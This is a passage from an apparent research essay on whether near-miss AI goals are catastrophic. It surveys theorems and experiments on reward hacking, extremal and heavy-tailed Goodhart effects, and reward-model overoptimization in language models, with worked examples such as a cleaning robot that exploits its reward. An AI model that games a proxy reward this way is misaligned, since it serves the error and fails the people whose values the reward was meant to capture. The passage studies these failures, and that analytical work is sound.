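Human value can fall all the way to its minimum only if the feasible region contains a state that no other state beats on every attribute and that doesn't beat any other state on every attribute. Every such goal does perfectly well only if a single state is best on every attribute, so that there are no trade-offs to get wrong. Cross and colleagues regard both shapes of region as unnatural, and most real cases presumably lie between them.

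The examples in *Value is Fragile* all involve a missing value, and this theorem shows that including every value isn't enough to guarantee a good result. But the theorem doesn't limit how wrong the trade-offs can be. A goal that gives meals a billion times as much weight as satisfaction would meet its conditions, though few people would call that goal close to the right one.

### Reward functions that disagree somewhere

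In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove another result with a universal quantifier, which is easy to mistake for the claim that value is fragile to almost all small errors. They study agents that earn rewards for their actions over time. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. They call a proxy reward function and a true one hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

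For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. This pair of reward functions is hackable because the robot gets more reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two.

If the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable relative to what she values, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room. It becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. Its average reward is 0.9, and its work is worth 1.9 to the owner on average. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the reward to 1 but lowers the value to 1.

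The general theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions where the robot can choose freely among all policies. In such an environment, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot does each thing. If two such sums have different weights, and the robot can adjust all the frequencies slightly, some adjustment will raise one sum and lower the other. The theorem still holds if the robot is limited to policies that are close to optimal, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

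So essentially every imperfect reward function is hackable. But it takes very little to be hackable. If the owner pays 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen, the pair is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic 99.5% of the time than the kitchen every time. Yet a robot that maximises its pay will clean all three rooms, and the owner loses nothing. In logical form, the theorem is

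$$\forall g\;\; \exists\, \pi, \pi' : \quad g \text{ and } f \text{ rank } \pi \text{ and } \pi' \text{ in opposite orders}$$

for every proxy $g$ apart from the two exceptions. Ruin doesn't appear in the formula. Skalse and colleagues themselves describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also remarked in 2022 that nobody had yet rigorously established the argument that even slightly wrong rewards could be catastrophic because they lead an AI to seek power.

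They found that safe proxies are possible more often when the set of policies is finite. For any true reward function, at least one other is unhackable with it, ranks the policies differently and doesn't treat them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original statement left out: when policies are plotted by how often each one does each thing, they must not all lie on a single line. If they do, a reward function can only rank them in one order, rank them in the reverse order or treat them all as equal, so no safe proxy of this kind exists.

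The same paper extends the impossibility result from wrong rewards to wrong beliefs. An agent may have exactly the right reward function but an imperfect model of what its actions will cause. If it can choose from a large enough set of policies, it will rank some pair of them the wrong way round, unless its model produces exactly the right ranking or makes all policies look equally good. So an AI with perfect values could still prefer the worse of two policies, though again the theorem doesn't show how much worse.

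### One world where slight errors are ruinous

A near miss can be catastrophic without looking like a spike. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a mistake that an AI could easily make when it learns from people's choices, which is to treat a means as an end. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may conclude that she likes vegetables.

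The example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward. From there, it can try to reach an intermediate state, which gives a reward of $-1$ per step. Once in the intermediate state, it can stay indefinitely or move on to a goal that gives a large reward $M$. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time for another chance.

Suppose $M$ is 1,000 and the agent gets a chance to leave the common state once in every 100 steps on average. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 999, or 9.8 per step. Now suppose the AI's reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 50, because people often choose to go there. Under this reward function, staying in the intermediate state earns 50 per step, while the full circuit earns only 10.3. The AI therefore stays there forever, at a true reward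 of −1 per step, which is the worst result possible.

Any false reward above about 10 has the same effect. On a scale from −1 to 1,000, a false reward of that size is an error of roughly 1%, at one state out of three. This is consistent with the bound for uniform closeness, which limits the loss to twice the largest error, or about 22 per step. Achievable averages range only from −1 to 9.8, so even the largest possible loss is within that bound. The best reward is large but rarely available, so an error that is small compared with the rewards can be large compared with what the agent can earn on average.

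In this example, Marklund and colleagues measure confusion by how far the AI's reward function has moved from each state's true reward towards its long-term value, which includes the rewards the state leads to. They prove that for any minimum amount of confusion, however slight, if $M$ is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough, then every reward function with at least that much confusion leads to the worst result.

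This theorem covers every error of one type, but only in one small world whose numbers depend on the size of the error. They expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in, but they say the theorem applies only to their example. It still adds something to the spike construction, because the mistake has a plausible source. They also show that a standard method of learning rewards from people's choices would make this mistake if people choose partly with the future in mind and the method assumes they don't.

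### What an existence proof is good for

Suppose a company claims that any AI whose goal passes its test $T$ is safe to give unlimited power. In symbols, with $R(g)$ meaning that $g$ is ruinous,

$$\forall g:\; T(g) \Rightarrow \neg R(g)$$

The company's claim was about every goal, so a single catastrophic goal that passes the test refutes it. The goal can be as unnatural as the spike, and it doesn't matter whether any training process would ever produce it.

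The company would then have to weaken its claim or strengthen its assumptions. The finite and continuous constructions need both a test that allows a large error somewhere and an optimiser strong enough to find it, so the company could try to rule out either one. Capping the error at every outcome rules out the large error. Cross and colleagues would rather limit the optimiser, for example by building quantilizers, than rely only on training before deployment.

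The company could also try to reduce the average error. If the test distribution gives every outcome a probability of at least $d$, and the average error is at most $e$, then the error at any one outcome is at most $e/d$, and the loss is at most $2e/d$. So for any fixed test distribution that covers a finite world, some average error is low enough to be safe. With a million equally likely outcomes, an average error below 0.00000005 would limit the loss to 0.1. But for any fixed average error above zero, some test distribution gives the worst outcome so little probability that a catastrophic goal can have an average error that low. A developer who reports a low average error therefore hasn't shown that the AI is safe unless she also shows that the error is low enough for the distribution she used.

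These proofs don't show how likely a catastrophic goal is. They show that at least one goal that passes is catastrophic, which is true whether such goals make up nearly all of the goals that training produces or almost none. In the continuous world, infinitely many goals that pass are catastrophic and infinitely many are harmless, such as those with the spike on an outcome that people already like best. Counting them therefore doesn't show which kind is more likely. The probability of a catastrophic goal could even be exactly zero although such goals exist, just as a dart has zero probability of landing on any particular mathematical point of the board although it could land on any of them.

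An existence proof comes closest to a prediction when someone is deliberately looking for a catastrophic goal. A saboteur who could give the AI any goal that passed the test would choose a catastrophic one, however rare such goals were. Ordinary training doesn't search for catastrophic goals, so a developer who isn't worried about sabotage needs to know how often training produces them by accident.

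## Models that put a probability on near-miss goals

Given a distribution over departures, anyone can calculate how often near misses are ruinous. Take the earlier railway case, in which one of the AI's four scores, chosen at random, is a random number from 0 to 1. An AI with unlimited optimising power crashes the trains 2.5% of the time, as we saw, but most of its mistakes are milder:

| What the AI chooses | How often | Human value |
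|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 75% | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 20% | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 2.5% | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 2.5% | 0.0 |

Its choices are worth 0.825 on average, compared with 0.9 for an AI with the true value function. More than half of the loss comes from unnecessary turns by the second train, which are only a nuisance. For this distribution, value is fragile to some small errors but not to almost all of them.

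### More errors and more search

Four outcomes are too few to show what a powerful search does. Suppose there are a million, of which 5% are worth 0.9 and the rest are worth nothing. Again, choose some outcomes at random and replace the AI's scores for them with random numbers from 0 to 1. If the AI can search all million outcomes, the results are:

| Wrong scores | Share of all outcomes | Chance that the AI picks a worthless outcome |
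|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% |

A single wrong score does damage only if it exceeds 0.9, which happens 10% of the time, and belongs to a worthless outcome, which happens 95% of the time. With a hundred wrong scores, at least one almost certainly exceeds 0.9. The AI then picks the outcome with the highest wrong score, which is a random outcome because the errors fell at random. The chance of a worthless choice therefore levels off at 95% because 95% of outcomes are worthless. If half of all outcomes were good, it would level off at 50%.

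A weaker AI might examine only a random sample of outcomes and pick the one it scores highest. With 10,000 wrong scores, its chance of picking a worthless outcome depends on the size of the sample:

| Outcomes examined | With the true value function | With the near-miss goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | almost never | 60% |
| 10,000 | almost never | 95% |
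| 1,000,000 | never | 95% |

An AI that examines ten outcomes usually fails because it finds nothing good, while one that examines ten thousand usually fails because it finds an error. The best sample size is about 80, at which the AI fails 8.8% of the time. The goals and their distribution are the same in every row, but the share of near misses that are ruinous rises from about a tenth to nearly all as the search grows.

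These illustrations depend heavily on the assumption that each wrong score replaces the true one, and so contains no information about how good the outcome is. Suppose the AI instead adds a random number from 0 to 1 to the true score of each of the 10,000 outcomes. About 500 of these outcomes are good, and the highest score among them is almost 1.9. No worthless outcome can score more than 1, so the AI picks a good one practically every time. There are as many wrong scores as before, and they can be off by as much, but the probability of ruin has dropped from 95% to almost zero.

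### Extremal Goodhart

The version with replaced scores is a clear example of extremal Goodhart, the argument that Carlsmith considers the closest thing to a general case for fragility. The argument is named after Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes this from a milder problem called regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. If you choose basketball players by height alone, you'll get a fairly good team but miss some better, shorter players. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation takes you outside the range where the correlation exists, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk.

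In the million-outcome example, the AI's scores and the true values have a correlation of 0.96, high enough to satisfy most developers. But the AI has misjudged every outcome it scores above 0.9, and among those outcomes the correlation is zero. A strong search ends up among these outcomes, which a weak search mostly avoids.

Carlsmith noted that someone would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. A partial answer covers errors that are added to the true score. For these, whether the correlation breaks down depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

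### Light and heavy tails

Suppose an AI can choose from a million options whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best option is worth about 4.9. If the AI's errors are also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its favourite option has on average

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.5^2}} \approx 89\%$$

of the best available value.

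Now suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.01, which is also bell-shaped but has much fatter tails. Half of the errors are smaller than 0.01, so the typical error is more than thirty times smaller than in the normal case. Yet about 640 of the million options have an error above 5, and the largest error is likely to be in the thousands. The AI picks the option with the largest error, whose true value is on average no better than that of a random option, so nearly all of the 4.9 is lost.

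The difference appears only when the search is large enough:

| Options searched | Best true value | Largest normal error | Largest Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 3,200 |

(The first two value columns give averages. The largest Cauchy error has no finite average, so the last column gives the level that one option exceeds on average.)

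With a million options, normal errors almost always cause only a mild loss of value, while Cauchy errors almost always lose nearly all of it. Yet a developer who measured only the typical error would prefer the goal with Cauchy errors, because its typical error is smaller.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. They write the AI's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential curve $e^{-tx}$. In one of their models, optimisation means keeping only the options that score at least $t$, then raising $t$. If $X$ is independent of $V$ and heavy-tailed, and large values of $V$ are sufficiently rarer than large errors, then under some regularity conditions

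$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, selection produces no improvement. But if the errors have tails lighter than any exponential, and $V$ has no upper bound, expected true value grows without limit. A high score can come from a good option or a large error, and harder selection favours whichever is more common.

Kwa and colleagues' other model is closer to how companies train language models. Developers reward a language model for high scores but penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour, and they usually measure the change by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

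For example, suppose that under the original model the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the original model. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 0.001% also adds at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003. Exploiting rarer, more extreme errors therefore gives the same gain with less divergence. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, which isn't heavy-tailed, both changes would require a divergence of about 10. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and Kwa and colleagues point out that training needn't find it.

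"Catastrophic" here also means only that the optimisation fails to raise the average true value. When errors are independent of value, keeping only high-scoring options can't lower that average below its starting level. How bad the failure is depends on the starting options. If they are a chatbot's ordinary answers, the result is an ordinary answer. Carlsmith's version of extremal Goodhart starts from all the ways of arranging the matter and energy within reach, and a random one of those would have nobody alive in it.

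In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about choosing the best of $n$ answers. They consider sub-Weibull rewards, whose tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ up to scaling and can be heavy when $\theta$ is below 1. They prove that the average reward of the chosen answer then grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, and conclude that choosing the best of $n$ avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart.

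This bound limits how much the proxy reward can rise, but gives little information about how much of the rise is true value. Take errors with the tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, again at a scale of 0.01. The largest of a million errors is about 1.9, well below the best true value of 4.9. The largest of a trillion is about 7.6, which exceeds the best true value of about 7. With tails of this kind, the problem still appears, but only in a far larger search. The theorem doesn't cover Cauchy errors, because their tails are too heavy.

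### Errors that depend on value

Independence is a strong assumption about the distribution over departures. It means the AI is as likely to overrate a terrible outcome as a wonderful one, and by as much. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate this assumption, and give an example of how much it matters.

Let the true values be standard normal. If the errors are normal with variance 4 and independent of value, hard selection still produces unlimited true value. Now remove the error from every option whose value is above 1 or below −1, and leave the others as they were. The AI's goal has become more accurate, and it's never wrong about the best options. But a very high score is now far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an excellent option with none, so the true value of what the AI selects never gets far above 1 in the limit. (Kwa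 and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because among the options with errors, the ones worth nearly 1 reach a high score most easily. Either way, the unlimited gains have disappeared.)

Other researchers have tried to classify the possible results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption that earlier work had made. Suppose the true goal $G$ and the error are jointly normal with mean 0, variances $a$ and $b$, and covariance $c$. If $a$ is greater than $b$, then for a high threshold $m$ on the AI's score $M$,

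$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

With $a=1$, $b=0.25$ and $c=0$, true value rises by 0.8 for each one-point rise in the threshold. The correlation between score and value among the selected options goes to zero, so the score can no longer be used to pick the best of them, but they are all very good. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Under their assumptions, the result is still good even if the errors depend on value.

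In their other example, the goal can't fall below 0, the errors are heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the threshold rises, expected true value approaches 0, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter. If the probability of an error above $m$ is $1/m^2$, then at a threshold of 100 the expected value of the goal is about 1/10,000. If the probability is $1/m^4$, it is about 1/100,000,000. In this example the lighter-tailed errors are more closely tied to bad outcomes, so a large error is stronger evidence that an outcome is worthless.

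So someone who argues from tails has to know where the errors fall as well as how large they get. If an employee learns to flatter her boss, the boss will overrate her exactly when her work is poor, and no amount of data on the size of the boss's misjudgements would show that.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about human preferences an objective must contain before a very capable AI can safely pursue it. This differs from starting with the true goal and adding errors.

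In this model, a designer's true reward function $r^*$ gives each outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The AI gets a proxy, $\hat r$, which also scores only outcomes and must be fixed before the AI learns how the world works. The AI then learns exactly which outcomes each policy leads to, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They compare two kinds of ignorance to decide what counts as a catastrophe. An uninformed policy contains no information about either the world or human preferences. One example is an untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot, which will probably fall over and lie there. The best expected reward from any such policy is the contemporary value, $V_0$, which is roughly what the world is worth before a capable AI arrives.

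An uninformed reward function also contains no information about the world or human preferences, but a capable AI pursues it. If a superintelligent robot maximised the output of an untrained network, it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected true reward from any uninformed reward function is the primordial value, $\bar V$. This is probably close to zero and far below $V_0$, so the incompetent robot does less harm than the competent one. A catastrophe is an expected reward below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V$ and $V_0$.

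They use mutual information, $I(r^*;\hat r)$, to measure how much the proxy conveys. This is the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If a designer sends $k$ bits about her preferences, whether as code, ratings or written principles, the proxy can't contain more than $k$ bits about them.

The theorem has two main conditions. The rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, and the true reward must be independent of what the AI is able to bring about. If the AI then achieves an expected true reward of at least $V^\dagger$,

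$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance a capable AI could have of bringing about any single outcome if it tried. $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an AI pursues the best uninformed reward function. The function $d$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the stated probabilities.

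A special case in the paper makes the formula easier to follow. Every outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. Say that 1% of outcomes are safe, that the AI can bring about any given outcome with probability one in a million, and that a random policy is safe 90% of the time. In this case $\bar V$ alone can replace $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$. For the AI to be safe at least half the time, the proxy must contain at least

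$$1{,}000{,}000 \times d(0.5 \,\|\, 0.01) \approx 2.3 \text{ million bits}$$

The million comes from the designer not knowing which outcomes the AI will be able to reach. She could easily name one safe outcome, but the AI probably couldn't reach it. In effect, she needs a contingency plan that covers a million different situations and puts a safe outcome at the top of the list in about half of them.

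With a hundredth of that information, the AI reaches a safe outcome at most about 3% of the time, compared with 90% for a random policy. In this model, value is fragile to almost all errors when the objective contains too little information.

The 2.3 million bits would fit in a 300-kilobyte file, smaller than most photographs, but Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic cases would require a prohibitive number of bits. In their example of a coding agent, each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and the plan might need to cover millions or billions of them.

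The result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent, which means that nobody can learn anything about one outcome's reward from another's. For example, knowing that people hate a future in which a plague kills everyone on a Monday would not help you predict what they think of the same plague on a Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Rewards are equal within each group and independent between groups, and $p$ becomes the chance that the AI can reach a group.

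They argue that grouping similar outcomes doesn't help much, because such outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so a group may be as hard to reach as any one of its members. That seems plausible for narrow groups. But if a group is broad, such as all the futures in which people are healthy and free, a capable AI could probably bring about at least one of them most of the time. If it could do so even half the time, the requirement in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than five. The result therefore depends on how broad a group can be before people care much about the differences within it.

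### Whether "virtually any" includes near misses

The claim that Marklund and colleagues make about "virtually any" objective applies to a near-miss goal only if that goal contains too few bits.

By some measures of closeness, a near-miss goal contains far more bits than the theorem's minimum. Take the million outcomes again, with 5% of them good and 10,000 wrong scores. A complete and correct list of which outcomes are good contains about 286,000 bits, and the near-miss goal contains 99% of those bits, or about 283,500. If the AI can bring about any outcome, $p$ is 1, and with a threshold of 0.5 the theorem's lower bound is about half a bit. The near-miss goal contains several hundred thousand times that much, yet a full search for the highest-scoring outcome still ends badly 95% of the time, so a goal can far exceed the theorem's minimum and still be ruinous.

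The answer is different if "near miss" means that the goal agrees with people on everything they have checked. A billion comparisons between pairs of outcomes contain at most a billion bits. If rewards are independent across outcomes and the requirement is a trillion bits, an objective that fits all billion comparisons still contains far too little information. A developer might well call this goal close to human values, because it has passed every test. The theorem would cover it, and in that sense "virtually any" includes some near misses.

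If human preferences are so irregular that a sample of outcomes gives little information about the others, the paper supports the view that value is fragile to almost all small errors in goals that are close on the sample. It doesn't support that view for goals that are correct about nearly every possible outcome.

### Limited capability can be safe and useful

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an AI that starts with the best uninformed policies and gives more weight to those that do well on the proxy, with a parameter $\lambda$ setting how strongly. This is the same exponential rule as in the railway example, applied to policies instead of outcomes. If the designer can send any number of bits above zero, some proxy within that budget and some level of $\lambda$ will make the AI do better than the contemporary value. The only special condition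 is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

This is an existence result too, so it doesn't apply to every proxy. Under the exponential rule, when an AI with no optimising power gains a little, expected human value changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}[f]\right|_{k=0} = \operatorname{Cov}(f,g)$$

where the covariance is taken over the starting distribution. A little optimisation helps if the AI's scores and the human scores tend to rise together. At the railway junction, the goal that gives the crash a score of 1 has a covariance of −0.01 with human value, so even the weakest optimiser does slightly worse than chance. If the crash scored 0.9 instead, the covariance would be 0.0025 and a very weak optimiser would help a little.

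The right amount of power isn't easy to find in practice, because the developer would need to know the true value of the results. In the million-outcome example, she would have to stop at about 80 outcomes, but she couldn't tell that from the AI's own scores, which keep going up past that point.

The paper also suggests letting the AI keep learning what people want while it acts. The designer could then answer questions only about situations that arise. The theorem assumes a fixed objective, so it doesn't cover such an AI.

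### Catastrophe as an average

In an early version of that paper, Marklund and colleagues defined catastrophe by reference to an AI that pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* explains why they now regard this as a problem. The definition makes sense only if AIs with unrelated goals cause disasters, and whether they do is a fact about the environment that somebody would have to establish first.

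Their new definition uses the two reference points from earlier, the baseline value $V^\emptyset$ (no AI) and the orthogonal value $V^\perp$ (a world unrelated to what humans want). For a degree of catastrophe $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \leq \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset$$

In a small grid world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good position people have already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they would make without the AI. An AI that reduced the total to 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic, because it would undo half of what human effort achieves.

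This makes it possible to say how bad a result is without assuming what caused it. But $V$ is an expected value, averaged over the designer's uncertainty, so it describes a method of building AIs rather than any single AI. Suppose that human signallers at the railway junction achieve 0.8 on average, and that random switch settings, worth 0.5, serve as the orthogonal value. The AIs with one randomly replaced score achieve 0.825 on average. Deploying one of these AIs is beneficial by this definition, even though one in forty will crash the trains.

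The average may be the right measure when crashes are survivable and there will be many junctions, but it is less helpful for a single AI that will control the whole future. To tell which reading of fragility is true, we need to know what share of near misses are ruinous, and an average can hide this completely.

### Which distribution is justified?

The results of using a uniform distribution depend on how we describe the goal, so it isn't a neutral choice. Instead of listing four scores for the junction, we could start from 0.9 and subtract a penalty of 0.5 if the first train turns, 0.2 if the second turns, and another 0.2 if both do. This describes the same human values. Suppose we pick one of the three penalties at random and replace it with a random number from 0 to 1. Sending both trains straight on remains the best plan whatever the new penalty is, so the AI never causes a crash. If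 the new penalty can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so that the AI might count a crash as a bonus, it causes one 5% of the time.

In each version exactly one thing is wrong, and we chose both the thing and its new value uniformly. The chance of a crash is 2.5%, 0% or 5%, depending on the description. The idea of a small random error doesn't determine which of these answers is right. Random edits to a written specification have the same weakness, because their effects depend on the language it is written in.

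There is more reason to use a simplicity prior. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning tends to produce simple functions, and they suggest this prior as a natural model of how an AI gets its goal. But calculating a probability from it still requires choosing a universal machine.

Even once the machine is fixed, a simplicity prior gives very different probabilities to different departures from the true goal. Suppose that every extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability. To give one wrong score to one of a million outcomes, a description needs about 20 bits to identify the outcome and perhaps 10 more to state that there is an exception. A goal with any particular exception is therefore about a billion times less probable than the true goal, and the million possible goals with one exception are together about a thousand times less probable. Each additional scattered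 exception divides the probability by another thousand. Goals with 10,000 scattered errors, which failed 95% of the time under full search, have practically zero probability.

Leaving something out has the opposite effect because it shortens the description. If human values took 1,000 bytes to write down and the part about boredom took 20, the version without boredom would be 160 bits shorter. A simplicity prior would make it $2^{160}$ (about $10^{48}$) times more probable than the full version. The omissions in *Value is Fragile* are therefore much more probable under this prior than the narrow spikes in the existence proofs.

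But training also involves data. Suppose each relevant human judgement is twice as likely if people value variety as if they don't. After 160 independent judgements the odds are even, and after 200 they favour the true goal by about a trillion to one. Human writing contains far more than 200 complaints about boredom, which supports Katja Grace's view that machine learning will rarely omit such a value entirely. The prior would matter more for values that rarely affect what people say or do today, such as how much variety they would want over a billion years.

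To predict what will happen, we need the distribution of goals that training produces, including the effects of whatever developers do to find and correct errors. The other candidate distributions are useful only as approximations to this one. Dovetail's *Formalizing the fragility of values* takes the middle position about this distribution. It restricts its claim to approximations of human values that would actually end up in an AI system, and to a plausible amount of optimisation.

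Both restrictions make the claim more relevant but harder to prove. In the million-outcome example, nearly every near miss was ruinous with unlimited search and randomly replaced scores, but hardly any were with errors that add to the true score. A mixture of the two kinds of error would give a sizeable fraction of each result, as Dovetail expects, but it hasn't yet estimated either fraction. It also expected much of the work needed to understand the question to be purely mathematical. Mathematics can turn a distribution of errors into a probability of ruin, but the proportions in the mixture depend on training, so researchers can find them only by examining trained systems.

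## What trained systems show about near-miss goals

Nobody can yet determine a trained system's goal from its parameters, so the evidence about which ways training makes that goal depart from the intended one is indirect. Researchers study the mistakes learned systems make and what happens when something optimises for those mistakes.

### Drawing a face and scoring one

Katja Grace is optimistic because machine learning already copes well with complicated things. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), she compares human values to human faces. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, so faces could be called fragile too. A child drawing from memory might well forget the nose. But a website that used a neural network to generate portraits of imaginary people almost never produced an obviously deformed face, let alone one without a nose. The one exception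 she mentions was a face of neon green goo. She thinks leaving boredom out of human values is more like the child's mistake than one the network would make.

She also asks what small error in a well-trained system's values would be catastrophic. The system might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, but she can't describe a difference this slight that would lead to catastrophe.

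Critics reply that generating portraits tests the wrong ability. A face generator produces typical faces, while a powerful optimiser searches for whatever scores highest under its goal. An equivalent test with faces would search all possible images for the one that a network scores as most facelike, and that image might not look like a face. When Google's DeepDream program adjusted pictures to activate a network's detectors more strongly, the results were surreal.

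Grace's defenders correctly answer that nobody uses face models this way, and that a portrait generator asked for its most typical face produces an ordinary one. But the most typical face isn't the highest-scoring face, just as the most typical essay isn't the best essay. The generator is more like an AI that imitates what people usually do, whereas an agent that maximises a learned goal is much more like the search for the top score. So the portraits are good evidence that learning captures familiar cases, but weak evidence about the extreme cases a strong optimiser would seek out.

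Faces are also unusually easy to check, because people can see at a glance whether a picture shows one. A fifty-year plan is harder to judge. And a bad portrait does no harm, so one failure in a million would be an excellent record for a portrait website. But a system with the same failure rate that made a billion irreversible decisions would get about a thousand of them wrong.

In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model generates $n$ typical answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the method can test generating and scoring together.

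### When models optimise a learned reward

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict those labels. They optimised for the proxies either by picking the answer with the highest proxy score from up to 60,000, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that its answers score higher.

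The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and the original model's gold score is 0, the curves fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The decline comes from $\beta$, which was smaller for larger proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after trying only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

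By this formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to 0, its starting level, at twice that distance. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, the score would return to 0 at about 50 billion, assuming the formula still held. Past that point, the score given by the formula keeps falling without limit. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because independent errors with light enough tails would have let the gold score keep rising.

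These curves are averages over many questions. For a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the results were much more erratic:

| Answers searched | Subject of the winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

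In one example, the right answer is "a sponge", but the gold model scores "a pothole" higher. So the gold model only approximates human judgement, and the experiment leaves out any loss from the gold model's mistakes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Training directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that do this, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

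Grace expects the gap between learned and true values to shrink as the AI sees more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and recorded how high the gold score got before any decline. With $M$ comparisons, the peak followed a curve of the form

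$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

The peak grows slowly. Even if $a$ were zero, squaring the number of comparisons would raise it by only about 41%. In their theoretical model, the amount of optimisation the data can support, measured by KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of $M$. More data does help, as Grace expects, but a developer who wants to optimise twice as hard may need to square the number of comparisons.

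### How far the true score falls

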